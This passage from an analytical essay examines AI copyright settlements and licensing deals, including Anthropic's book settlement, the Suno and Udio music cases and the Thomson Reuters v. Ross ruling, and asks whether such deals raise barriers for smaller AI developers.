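The court also received 54 objections or comments. Many writers thought $3,000 was too little when the law allowed $150,000. Others wanted Anthropic to delete its models, name its sources in Claude's answers, stop training on scanned books or join a licensing scheme. The judge overruled them all, saying such remedies went beyond what the settlement covered. One objector said the release was too narrow, and the judge replied that a narrow release helps the authors, who keep their right to sue over future misconduct.

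She struck out objections from people outside the class because they have no standing. Neither a startup worried about the going rate for pirated books nor a reader could have been heard. The judge in the Google Books case did consider competition, but that settlement would have given Google rights to sell books for years. Anthropic's settlement gave it no rights that a competitor lacks, so outsiders had less to object to.

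The lawyers first asked for $300 million in fees and then cut the request to $187.5 million. Judge Martínez-Olguín awarded them about $101.5 million, according to the *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) from Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about publishing scams. She also cut the awards for the three lead plaintiffs from $50,000 each to $15,000. Two law firms left out of the fees have appealed, and so has a class member who objects to the exclusion of unregistered books.

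### Who has been paid

By default, the author and publisher split the money equally if the publisher still holds the rights. Authors who own their books outright keep all of it. Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, expected about $21 million. Many authors resented sharing, and some got nothing because their publishers had never registered the copyright. The Authors Guild says Macmillan has offered to compensate its own authors for the loss, and the Guild hopes other publishers will do the same.

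Owners of books left off the settlement's list received nothing but kept their claims. Those claims are often worth little, since late registration usually rules out statutory damages. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement have filed their own suits. Most of their books qualify for statutory damages, so they can still seek up to $150,000 per book.

Anthropic was to pay in four instalments. It paid the third, of $450 million, on 19 August 2026, according to a court report cited in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The last $450 million was due by September 2027, or within 30 days of a stock market flotation that raised at least $10 billion. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so the money is now due in December. The settlement's administrator planned to send out the first payments, $2,203.56 for each undisputed book, in the week of 23 November. Faisal (2026)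 reported in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* that they had started to arrive. The remaining 30 percent or so will follow Anthropic's last instalment.

### The sums beside the companies' money

*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites a leaked financial statement showing that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

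| Payment | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp licence, about $50 million a year | OpenAI's 2025 revenue | 0.4% |
| News Corp licence, about $50 million a year | OpenAI's 2025 payments to Microsoft | 0.3% |
| Authors' settlement, $1.5 billion | Anthropic's revenue in the quarter it signed | 107% |
| Authors' settlement, $1.5 billion | Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | 9%, or about eight days |

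The settlement cost more than a quarter's revenue when Anthropic signed it. A little over a year later, the same sum equalled about eight days of sales. Anthropic could pay because investors expected this kind of growth. It had just raised $13 billion in a single round, and the agreement tied the later instalments to further fundraising. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise at least $56 billion.

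A typical American startup raises perhaps $10 million to $20 million in its first large round of venture funding. A $15 million round would cover less than four months of News Corp's licence or a settlement over about 5,000 pirated books, with nothing left for computers or staff. A few young companies raise far more. Mistral, for example, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, enough for several news licences. So costs like these would not keep out every competitor, but they would favour the ones with rich backers.

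The $3,000 a book was the price of piracy, though, so a startup that gets its books lawfully doesn't have to pay it. Under Alsup's reasoning, a company may buy a printed copy, scan it and train on the result. If used copies cost $10 each, all 482,460 books would cost about $5 million, plus the scanning. Other judges may disagree, and his ruling on training binds only the three named plaintiffs. But while his ruling stands, the settlement makes piracy expensive and adds little to the cost of entering the market lawfully.

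Developers have paid more per book for permission than Anthropic paid to settle piracy claims. In 2024 HarperCollins, a News Corp publisher, offered some of its non-fiction authors $2,500 each for a three-year training licence and kept the same amount. Bloomberg identified the buyer as Microsoft. Anthropic's settlement with authors comes to about $214 a file if it is spread over the roughly seven million pirated files instead of the listed books. Many of those files were duplicates or books that could never have qualified for the settlement, but a developer weighing the risk of piracy would have to count them all.

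### Do the deals hold the companies back?

The settlement is the better example of constraint. Owners are getting substantial payments, a judge examined the terms in public, and Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. Writer Beware calls it the largest recovery ever in a copyright suit, which should discourage other developers from using pirate libraries. Those developers also now know that a court may let hundreds of thousands of owners sue together. Unlike the cigarette companies' per-pack charge, the payment is a lump sum for past conduct, and no competitor has to match it.

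The settlement changed Anthropic's behaviour less than its size suggests. Anthropic says it had not used the pirated collections in its commercial models, and the company keeps its scanned library. Outsiders will receive a written certificate that the pirated collections were destroyed, but will not otherwise check. The penalty was frightening for Anthropic in 2025 but is small for it now, so it may deter an established company less than a startup, which cannot count on growing fast enough to pay.

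The settlement also deprived other developers of two appellate rulings. The Ninth Circuit never decided whether the class was proper, so a small company facing a similar suit cannot tell whether it must answer to a handful of authors or half a million. The authors who lost on the training question were paid and the case ended, so no appeal tested Alsup's ruling, and a startup that wants to rely on it has only one trial judge's opinion. Anthropic had good reasons to settle because its survival was at stake, so these losses are better seen as a side effect than as the aim.

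The news licences constrain developers less. News Corp and the Times get paid, and contracts may give them some control over how their articles appear. But no announced deal requires OpenAI or Amazon to stop doing anything, and the payments are trivial for the buyers. Lemley and Noti-Victor's suspicion fits these deals better than it fits the settlement. If a court accepted the deals as proof of a market, a newcomer paying a flat fee could be unable to afford what costs OpenAI 0.4 percent of its revenue. So far, though, publishers keep selling to several buyers at once and usage-based pricing is spreading, neither of which would make much sense in a plan to shut rivals out.

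### What the contracts hide

To test that suspicion, an outsider would need the price paid for training alone, separate from display and live access. No such price is public for any of the big news deals. Reported totals also don't separate guaranteed money from payments that depend on use and credit that a publisher may never spend.

Some clauses would matter more than the price. A publisher might have promised to charge other developers at least as much, or to always give the buyer its best terms. A licence might include a release for past copying, which would make it partly a settlement, or a statement that the buyer does not think it needed permission. Outsiders can rule out exclusivity only when the same publisher appears on several developers' lists, so if a publisher has announced a single deal, they cannot tell whether it is free to make another.

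Unlike drug companies, which must report their patent settlements to a regulator, AI developers do not have to report their licences. Judges in the copyright cases can order the parties to hand over their licences, but these often stay under seal. A startup may therefore have to pay because of a contract it was never allowed to read.

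## The record of AI music settlements

Suno and Udio, two American startups, turn a typed request into a finished song with vocals within seconds, and users have been able to put these songs on Spotify alongside those of human artists. The record labels that sued them were therefore suing new competitors as well as alleged infringers, so their settlements resemble the drug cases more closely than the news licences do.

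### From lawsuit to partnership

Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record companies, sued both startups in June 2024, asking for up to $150,000 per recording. Crowell & Moring's *Major American Music Labels Sue Generative AI Music Platforms* (2024) called it the first lawsuit of its kind over AI-generated music. Suno answered in August that it had trained on nearly every music file of decent quality on the open internet, and that this was fair use. It also accused the labels of trying to shut down a competitor. Suno had been in talks with them before they sued, according to Complete Music Update's *Suno admits it trained on major-owned music, accuses labels of misusing copyright* (2024).

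In October 2025, Universal Music Group (2025) announced a settlement with Udio that included a payment to end the lawsuit and licences for both recordings and compositions. Udio would use the licences to build a subscription service, trained on licensed music, to open in 2026. Until then it would run its existing product as a "walled garden", where people could make songs but not take them elsewhere. Udio switched off downloads almost immediately, and after customers complained it gave them 48 hours to retrieve their songs. Warner settled with Udio on similar terms in November.

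Six days later, Warner also settled with Suno. Warner Music Group (2025) said that Suno would replace its models with licensed ones in 2026, stop free users from downloading songs, and limit paying users' downloads unless they paid extra. Artists and songwriters could choose whether their names, voices, likenesses and compositions appeared in new AI songs. That list leaves out the recordings, which the label usually owns. Suno also bought Songkick, a concert listings site, from Warner.

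None of the announcements gave a price. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that Suno's product chief, Jack Brody, said the company's agreements share revenue with rights holders, but he would not disclose the terms. No company announced that a label had taken shares in a generator. The evidence on equity is thin. AI Law Wiki's *News UMG Sony Suno Settlement Impasse April 2026* (2026) relays a trade report that Universal's talks with Suno had stalled over fees and equity. A label that owned part of a generator would profit whenever other generators stayed out of the market.

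The three labels now stand in different places.

| Label | Udio | Suno |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Settled and licensed, October 2025 | Still suing |
| Warner | Settled and licensed, November 2025 | Settled and licensed, November 2025 |
| Sony | Still suing | Still suing |

### What Suno changed

Suno released its licensed v6 models on 9 September 2026 and retired the old ones the same day. Brody said Suno had trained v6 from scratch, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). The training data combined Warner's music with information about which of two generated songs users preferred. Suno was also adding music from BMG, which signed a licence in August, and from artists who opted in through the distributor Believe. Anthropic's settlement with book authors did not require it to alter or withdraw any model, so Suno gave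 up more in this respect.

The download limits took effect on 3 September. Subscribers to the $8 plan can make 500 songs a month, as Suno (2026) told a court, but can now download only 20, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*. Those on the $24 plan can make 2,000 and download 60. Free users get seven downloads in total, although Warner and Suno had announced that they would get none. Suno's new terms also forbid users from recording songs to get around the limits.

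These limits resemble those in drug settlements where a generic maker agreed to sell only a small quantity. A song that stays on Suno cannot compete for streams on Spotify, and the labels had complained in 2024 that AI music would dilute the royalties paid to artists. If training on the recordings was illegal, the limits are mild, since a court might have ordered Suno to stop using its models. But if it was fair use, Warner had no right to restrict what Suno's customers do with their songs, and subscribers lost some use of their songs so that the two companies could end a lawsuit.

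As far as outsiders can tell, the money in these deals goes from the alleged infringer to the rights holder, the reverse of pay-for-delay. The only possible exception is Warner's sale of Songkick to Suno. If Warner sold the site for less than it was worth, the discount would be a payment to Suno for accepting the limits. Nothing suggests that it did, but a court reviewing the settlement would want to know the sale price.

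### The musicians on the recordings

A session guitarist who played on a Warner recording has no say in whether Warner licenses it. In June 2026, the American Federation of Musicians, a 70,000-member union, sued Universal and Warner for licensing its members' recordings to Suno and Udio without paying or crediting the musicians. According to the Miami Herald's *Musicians shortchanged by AI deals with labels, lawsuit alleges*, the union says the labels received "significant compensation" for past infringement and did not share it with the musicians.

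The union relies on a clause in its contract with the labels that requires payment and notice when a label uses a recording in a way the contract doesn't otherwise cover. Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians' union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss* sets out both sides' arguments. Universal says the clause sets no rate and instead applies the rate in whichever other union agreement governs the new use. No agreement governs AI, so Universal says it owes nothing. The union answers that the contract's terms on sampling, which cover loading part of a recording into a computer for use in another song, supply a rate for at least some of what AI music generators do.

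At a hearing in July, Judge Edgardo Ramos asked the labels why they shouldn't pay the people who made the music if they were now profiting from licensing it. The question is fair but doesn't settle what the contract means. Warner's lawyer told him that earlier gaps, over video games and foreign licensing, were filled through bargaining, which supports the labels' view that the parties still have to negotiate a rate. The union's other argument looks stronger to a non-lawyer. The clause also requires notice, and on the labels' reading a company could escape that duty by never giving any.

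Universal replies that its AI licences ensure that artists and songwriters are paid, and Warner accuses the union of using the court to improve its position in contract talks. The American Federation of Musicians lists the lawsuit beside its demands for the next contract on its campaign page, *Human Made Human Paid*, and talks were due to resume on 3 November. Houghton (2026), in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*, reported that the judge was still considering the labels' motions to dismiss in mid-September, and that if the case goes ahead, the labels may have to hand over their AI contracts, which could include the unannounced prices.

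### The suits that go on

Universal and Sony's first complaint against Suno named 560 recordings as examples, because Suno would not say which recordings it had trained on. After seeing Suno's training data, they asked to add 61,026 more. Judge F. Dennis Saylor refused in August 2026 but suggested a separate, related suit. They filed one on 18 September, covering 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

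The first 560 recordings could cost Suno at most $84 million, at $150,000 each, which a company with annual revenue above $300 million could survive. The second suit could cost it up to $9 billion, according to Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026), more than the $5.4 billion at which investors valued the company in June. Both suits also accuse Suno of breaking YouTube's protection against downloading. Suno now admits in its court papers that it took audio from YouTube with a tool called YT-DLP, but denies that this was unlawful. If all three labels had settled in 2025, the public would probably not have that admission.

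In the second suit, the two labels also challenge v6, arguing that Suno found a roundabout way to train it on unlicensed music (Campbell 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Suno says v6 contains nothing from either label. But v6's preference data presumably came from people comparing songs made by the old models, which were trained on the labels' recordings. If the judge accepts this as copying, retraining from scratch and buying Warner's catalogue will not have protected Suno.

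Suno argues that the labels have misused their copyrights by engaging in "anticompetitive activities that extend an unlawful monopoly" over music. Under this defence, a court will not enforce a copyright if the owner has used it to break antitrust law, to extend its monopoly illegally, or to defeat the purposes of copyright law. Enforcement stops only while the misuse lasts, and the defendant need not have been harmed by it. If a court agreed with Suno, the labels would also have trouble enforcing the same copyrights against other generators.

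So far Suno has offered little to support the charge. Its answer doesn't specify what the labels did, when they did it or whether they acted together. Suno has used the same words since August 2024, more than a year before any of the settlements, so it cannot have made the charge in response to them. Udio's lawyers, from the same firm, have used identical language against Sony. The 2024 charge also covered Warner, now Suno's main partner. Suno would find it awkward to prove that the major labels' control of music is unlawful while it sells a product built on a licence from one of them. It repeated the defence in October in its answer to the second suit, and Judge Saylor has not ruled on it.

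On 30 October Suno asked the judge to pause the second suit until he decides the fair use question in the first. He had said in August that he could do this. According to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), the two sides now have until 22 June 2027 to ask for judgment in the first case without a trial, so a ruling is unlikely before the second half of that year. A pause would spare Suno the cost of defending two cases at once but would do little to reduce its legal risk. If it loses on fair use in the first case, which covers 560 recordings, it will have little defense left for the other 60,202 in the second.

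Sony has followed a similar course against Udio in New York. A judge refused to let Sony add more than 30,000 recordings to its original suit, and Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reports that the company then filed a second suit.

### Independent artists and songwriters

Independent labels that belong to a large group can get a licence without suing. Merlin, which negotiates for thousands of them, reached a deal with Udio in January 2026, and the publisher Kobalt reached one in April. Believe blocked distribution of Suno-made songs in April, then signed with Suno in September. BMG's agreement also settled any claim over Suno's past use of its music, although BMG had never sued.

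Artists without such backing have gone to court. Tony Justice, a country singer, filed proposed class actions against both generators in June 2025 on behalf of independent musicians. In September 2026 the songwriter Jason Isbell and three other artists filed another against Suno, alleging that it exploited their names and likenesses without consent. Suno says the claims have no merit. Isbell's suit differs from the labels' suits because an artist can object to a generator exploiting his name even if a court finds the training lawful.

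Companies with valuable catalogues are suing too. Round Hill, a music publisher, sued Suno and a data-scraping firm in August. It said that its damages could exceed $1 billion and that it does not intend to settle. Owners of rights in Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music sued in November, according to *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* (Chen, 2026). Most of these suits came after Suno began paying Warner. The payments may have encouraged other owners to ask for money, although Suno's rising value would have attracted them anyway.

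GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers in Germany, won a case against Suno in the Munich Regional Court on 31 July 2026. It had complained that Suno produced songs very close to hits such as "Forever Young". Suno disagrees with the decision and was considering an appeal (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*). German law has no general fair use defence, so the ruling has little bearing on the American cases. But it covers compositions, which a licence from a record label does not necessarily cover, and it is public, so any company that wants German customers for its music generator can consult it. Similar societies are suing Suno in Denmark and Canada.

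### Discipline or gatekeeping?

One reading of this history is that the labels caught two infringers and made them stop. Suno dropped the models it had trained on scraped music, and Udio closed off a product that people had used freely. Warner and Universal were paid for past use and will be paid in future. No news licence has made an AI developer change its product this much. Artists have also gained some control, since Warner says Suno songs won't use their voices without their consent.

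But it is also possible that the labels and a few chosen generators now decide who may enter the business. Suno and the labels that collect a share of its revenue would both earn more if no cheaper, unlicensed generator could take its customers. They would share the extra profit, a rent paid by people who make or listen to AI songs. A generator that wants major-label music has to pay the labels and get their approval for how its product works. Universal's agreement with Udio requires filters and a closed platform, so a startup that wanted to let users take their songs anywhere might not get a licence at any price.

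The labels have, however, licensed their music to more than one or two AI companies. Universal announced a deal with Stability AI within a day of its settlement with Udio, and says it has others with YouTube, TikTok, Meta and several smaller companies. In November 2025 Klay Vision, a startup that had not yet released a product, announced licences from all three major labels. Earlier that year ElevenLabs launched a music generator with music from Merlin's members and Kobalt. These companies had raised money and hired people who could negotiate with the labels. A developer without these resources would find it much harder to get a licence, but nobody has published evidence of a generator that tried to license the majors' music and was refused.

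The two generators also fared differently. Udio gave up downloads, and in September Music Business Worldwide still described its licensed service as forthcoming. Suno kept its product open while it retrained its models, and its valuation rose from $2.45 billion just before the Warner deal to $5.4 billion seven months later. Much of that rise reflects its growing revenue, but settling with Warner probably reassured investors. If the labels meant to choose which generators would succeed, Universal and Sony have so far failed, because Suno is the leading generator and both are still suing it.

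Universal's and Sony's suits against Suno make the gatekeeping theory harder to believe for now. Universal has licensed Udio but is suing Suno, Warner has licensed both, and Sony has licensed neither, which does not look like a joint plan. Warner cannot count on sharing protected profits with Suno while the other two labels may bankrupt it. The suits could also lead to a public ruling. If Suno wins on fair use, other generators can train without a licence. Suno has a strong incentive to argue the point well because it faces huge potential damages.

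For a new entrant, though, the same suits are frightening. Suno bought licences from Warner, BMG and Believe and retrained its models, yet it still faces a $9 billion claim. The labels can also cite those licences in court, both against Suno and against companies that never signed any. Universal and Sony may still settle. If they do so before Judge Saylor rules, Suno will have the money to pay them, but smaller companies will have to buy licences or litigate fair use themselves.

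## Court rulings and lawsuit data: does one firm's licence bind its smaller rivals?

Universal and Sony can show a judge the licences Suno bought from other music companies. Lemley and Noti-Victor's theory holds only if judges treat one company's licence as a reason to make other companies pay. The duty to pay must then hurt small developers, either because copyright owners enforce it against them or because it scares off their investors.

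### The circularity problem

OpenAI's objection that counting lost licence fees as harm is circular applies well beyond AI. A novelist could say that a review quoting three lines of her book cost her a fee, but she could have charged one only if the quotation was not fair use. Always counting lost fees would tilt the market-effect factor toward the owner in every case, while never counting them would let a company take for free what everyone else buys, such as stock photographs.

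The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, has taken a position between these extremes in two cases. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), journal publishers sued an oil company whose scientists photocopied articles for their own files. The publishers had little evidence of lost subscriptions, but the Copyright Clearance Center already sold companies permission to photocopy. The court counted the lost licence fees as harm, reasoning that copying is less fair when there is an easy way to pay for it. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, arguing that the licence market would become established only if courts rejected Texaco's defence, so the market was a poor reason to reject it.

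Texaco asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, then settled in 1995 before the justices acted. It paid more than $1 million and took a licence. The appeals court's rule still applied to other companies that photocopied journals, though nothing suggests that Texaco wanted that result.

The second case, *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), reached the opposite result. A publisher had printed small reproductions of seven concert posters and tickets in an illustrated history of the Grateful Dead. It had paid other owners for pictures in the same book but could not agree on a price for these. The court held that a publisher willing to pay for a licence may still rely on fair use, and that an owner cannot block a transformative use simply by selling licences for it.

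The difference lies in the purpose of the copying. Texaco's photocopies were used in the same way as the printed articles, while the shrunken posters were used as historical illustrations. An AI developer's licence should therefore carry little weight if the judge finds training transformative, but may carry a lot if not.

One firm's licences can weaken its smaller rivals' legal position without anyone planning it. The law professor James Gibson described in 2007 how cautious companies buy licences they may not need, and how courts then treat those purchases as proof of a market. Lemley and Noti-Victor say no market in training licences existed when the first AI suits began in 2022. By April 2026 there were about 280 licensing deals, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026). A developer that copied the web in 2020 can argue that nobody was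 selling licences then, but a startup that copies the same pages today cannot. A judge may not care about the date, because the statute refers to the "potential market". If the date does matter, it helps the companies that copied first.

### What judges and the Copyright Office said in 2025

In the authors' suit against Anthropic, Judge Alsup called training "exceedingly transformative". He assumed that a market in training licences could develop, but held that the authors had no right to it. Two days later, in the suit against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ignored lost licence fees because of the circularity problem, despite evidence that Meta had considered buying licences. Its staff had discussed spending as much as $100 million on book licences, but found that publishers often did not hold the rights they needed, and the company took the books from pirate libraries. On Lemley and Noti-Victor's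 theory, an incumbent's interest in licences should have weakened its defence, but Chhabria did not count Meta's interest against it.

He was more interested in dilution, which he thought could often defeat fair use, but the authors suing Meta had offered no useful evidence of it. If a later plaintiff proves dilution, developers will have to buy licences whether or not any incumbent bought one first. A small developer might do better than a large one under this theory, since its model would presumably produce fewer competing books.

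In a third California case, music publishers asked for an order restricting Anthropic's use of song lyrics in training. Judge Eumi Lee refused in March 2025, partly because the publishers were asking her to protect a licensing market before anyone had decided whether training required a licence.

The US Copyright Office came much closer to the position that Lemley and Noti-Victor fear. In the pre-publication version of a report on AI training, released in May 2025, it said that unlicensed use should count against a developer under the fourth fair use factor wherever licences are available to meet its needs. Where the barriers to licensing are insurmountable, the Office said, there is no market to harm. On this approach, each new deal makes it harder for the next developer to claim fair use for the same kind of material. An entrant might have to pay for news archives, which many publishers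 now license, but not for personal blogs, which almost nobody licenses.

The Office only advises, and Alsup and Chhabria disagreed with it on licence fees in their rulings the following month. In the earlier example, buying a licence to keep out a rival made sense only if q, the chance that it would bind everyone, was above one half. Neither judge gave such licences any weight, so buying one for that reason was a poor bet in California. The New York courts, which must follow *Texaco* as well as *Bill Graham*, may still treat them differently.

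### Ross Intelligence

The only appeals court to have ruled on AI training so far did so in a case against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had already closed. Three University of Toronto students founded Ross after entering an IBM competition, according to the court's opinion, Montgomery-Reeves's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026). Their search engine took a lawyer's question in plain language and returned passages from about ten million court opinions, which anyone may copy, but it did not write its own answers.

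The program needed examples to learn which passages answered which questions. Westlaw had plenty, because its editors write headnotes (short summaries of the legal points in an opinion) and link each one to the relevant passage. Ross asked for a licence, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor, according to the District of Delaware's 2025 opinion. Ross then hired LegalEase, which produced about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The lawyers who wrote the memos took thousands of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes.

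Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. Ross shut down its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the litigation, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). No court had yet considered fair use, so legal bills closed Ross before anyone knew how weak its legal position was.

The case continued after the defendant had closed its business. In 2023 Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge, decided that a jury should rule on fair use. In February 2025 he changed his mind and decided the question himself, in favour of Thomson Reuters. He had compared 2,830 headnotes with the memos and concluded that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 of them.

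He gave most weight to the effect on the market. Ross competed with Westlaw, and its copying also reduced what Thomson Reuters might earn by selling training data. A defendant has to prove fair use, and Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that Ross had not shown that there was no potential market for such data. Mondaq's *Copying Westlaw Headnotes to Train AI Legal Search Competitor* describes that market as hypothetical. Every licence that another developer signs makes it harder to prove that no such market exists or is likely to develop, and Lemley and Noti-Victor's argument is most persuasive on this point.

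### The Third Circuit on licensing

Thomson Reuters argued on appeal that Ross could have built its product from the opinions it already had, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*. Ross's lawyers relied on the same court's April 2026 decision that a website probably made fair use of copyrighted building standards. But they conceded at the hearing that Ross and Westlaw were the same to a user "at some level", according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*.

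The Third Circuit upheld Bibas's ruling on 29 September 2026. Its opinion is precedential, so federal trial judges in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania have to follow it. Delaware is especially important because many technology companies are incorporated there and copyright owners can sue them there.

Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had advertised its product against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. She accepted that training added an intermediate step, but called the use "minimally transformative at best", a phrase quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI* (2026).

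The court also found that the market for licensing headnotes as AI training text was "rapidly developing", according to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*. Thomson Reuters was training its own AI search tool on the headnotes, and the judges did not think the lack of licences to other companies disproved the market. Mills's headline makes the ruling sound broader than it was, because the court also relied on direct competition between the two products.

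This reasoning is bad for entrants but gives Lemley and Noti-Victor only partial support. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity argued in a brief supporting Thomson Reuters that there was an established licensing market for AI training data. According to Mills, the court did not need to rely on that market. Thomson Reuters had shown, by using its own headnotes, that a market was coming, and it had refused to sell them to the startup that wanted them. An owner who can prove a market this way does not have to wait for OpenAI or Amazon to buy a licence.

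Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, lists how Ross differs from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Its program did not generate text, the headnotes were less creative than novels, and it competed more directly with the copyright owner. Writing for rights holders, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the reasoning will extend to generative AI cases. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. A chatbot maker can distinguish itself from Ross on most of the points Jahner lists, but a startup that builds a medical or engineering search tool from a competitor's database probably cannot.

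### Are small developers worth suing?

Jing, who investigated the AI industry while working for the Federal Trade Commission, argued in July 2026 that the theory fails at the second step even if courts require licences. A suit over training data needs experts, depositions of engineers and often years of preparation. It costs about the same whether the defendant is a company worth $100 billion or a four-person startup. The plaintiff stands to win far less from the startup, which has usually spent its money on computing and will go bankrupt if it loses. Suing a startup also looks bad for a newspaper that wants public support.

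Her evidence is that the defendants are almost all rich companies, such as OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Google. She finds the same pattern in other fields. Companies that own patents but make no products tend to sue firms with plenty of cash, and a typical increase in a company's cash holdings roughly doubles its odds of being sued. Lawyers who bring group wage claims choose national chains over corner shops, because thousands of small claims add up. Securities lawyers choose large listed companies, because falls in their share prices produce large damages.

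Copyright owners are filing more suits. The tracker run by ChatGPT Is Eating the World counted 97 American cases in late March 2026 and 138 by the end of August. Kupferschmid (2026) notes in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* that most of the cases involve fair use. But these counts are a poor measure of the risk to small firms, because many of the suits are against OpenAI.

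The list of small defendants may also be short because most AI startups do not train large models. They rent one from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and build a product on top of it, so a copyright owner with a complaint about training has no reason to pursue them. Jing needs the share of small developers that train on disputed material and face a suit, but nobody has published that figure. Court records also omit letters that persuade a startup to change its plans.

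Ross is the obvious counterexample to Jing's prediction that owners would set precedents only against large defendants. Jing reasoned that nobody would want a landmark ruling against a company that had folded during the case, but Thomson Reuters pursued one for five years after Ross closed, and the main trade groups for record labels and music publishers filed a brief in support. Jing is right that Thomson Reuters will collect almost nothing, but it had something else to gain, as a simple example shows.

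Suppose a suit costs the owner $5 million and has an even chance of success. If the startup has only $4 million, the expected recovery is $2 million, so an owner who only wants damages will not sue. Now suppose the startup takes $3 million of the owner's sales each year, and its legal bills would force it to close regardless of who is right. The owner would regain more in sales than the suit cost in less than two years, even if it collected no damages.

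Jing's argument therefore works for owners such as newspapers and novelists, who want compensation and do not sell AI products. It is much weaker where the owner competes with the developer, as Thomson Reuters did and as the record labels do with music generators. Udio had announced only $10 million in funding when the three major labels sued it in 2024, although Jing counts it among the well-funded defendants. Her comparisons to workers and shareholders have the same limit, since neither group competes with the companies it sues.

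The patent comparison is also less clear than it looks. The research on cash covered publicly traded companies, so it can show which large firms patent owners prefer to target but not whether they spare small ones. Colleen Chien, a law professor, estimated in 2012 that at least 55 percent of the companies facing suits of this kind had less than $10 million in annual revenue. Jing herself partly explains this by describing one type of patent owner that sends thousands of nearly identical letters to small businesses and settles for a few thousand dollars each, because each extra letter costs almost nothing. She thinks copyright suits over training are too expensive for that tactic at present.

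### When enforcement becomes cheap

She accepts that collective licensing could change this. An organisation that represents thousands of owners can offer a standard contract and pursue anyone who declines it, at little extra cost per target. In 2024 the Copyright Clearance Center, whose photocopying licence decided the *Texaco* case, extended its standard corporate licence to cover the use of articles in companies' internal AI systems. That year GEMA, the German society that won against Suno, proposed charging music generators 30 percent of their net revenue.

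The same organisations could also help startups that struggle to get a large publisher's attention, especially if they charge a share of revenue, as GEMA proposed. Jing treats collective licensing and incumbents' deliberate strategy as separate risks, but they overlap. Incumbents' contracts help set the price of a standard licence, and a judge who sees that licence on sale has the kind of evidence that persuaded the court in *Texaco*.

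### Do investors stay away?

An entrant can suffer without being sued if investors expect a suit. Jing replies that sophisticated investors know copyright owners rarely sue poor companies, so the effect should be small. That may be true in a startup's first year, but an owner generally has three years to sue, and most courts count from when the owner discovers the copying, so the startup may still be a target once it has money.

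Investors have also been sued. After the file-sharing service Napster went bankrupt, Universal and EMI sued Hummer Winblad, the venture capital firm that had backed it. Napster's bankruptcy did not protect its investors, whereas Jing expects bankruptcy to end the matter. In interviews that the law professor Michael Carrier published in 2012, many music and technology executives recalled that the Napster ruling had dried up funding for digital music. They may overstate the ruling's effect, because they were speaking about ten years later, some had lost businesses, and the dot-com crash happened in the same period.

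Better numbers come from a case the defendant won, in which the Second Circuit ruled in 2008 that the cable company Cablevision could store customers' recorded programmes on its own servers. The economist Josh Lerner compared venture investment in American and European cloud computing before and after the ruling. He estimated that the ruling led to an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion of venture investment in the United States over two and a half years. A trade association for technology companies supported the study, and American cloud firms may have been growing faster for other reasons, but the results still suggest that investors care about copyright risk.

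Investors in AI have mostly tolerated that risk. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 before releasing a product. Suno's valuation more than doubled while two major labels were suing it. An early Suno backer, quoted by Jurcys and Fenwick, was more worried about licences than lawsuits. If Suno had started with record-label deals, he said, "I probably wouldn't have invested in it."

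His remark supports Jing on one point, because he was willing to fund a company that might face a suit. It also supports Lemley and Noti-Victor, because he thought licences would have prevented Suno from making the product it needed to make, so a rule requiring them from the start might have kept Suno out of the market. These examples also come from companies that raised money, and nobody can list the founders whom investors turned away because of copyright. Famous founders may also find it easier to raise money despite legal risk.

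Customers can have a similar effect. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have all promised to cover many business customers' costs if a copyright owner sues them over AI output. A startup can make the same promise, but a large company's lawyers may doubt that it could pay, and the startup then loses the sale even without a lawsuit.

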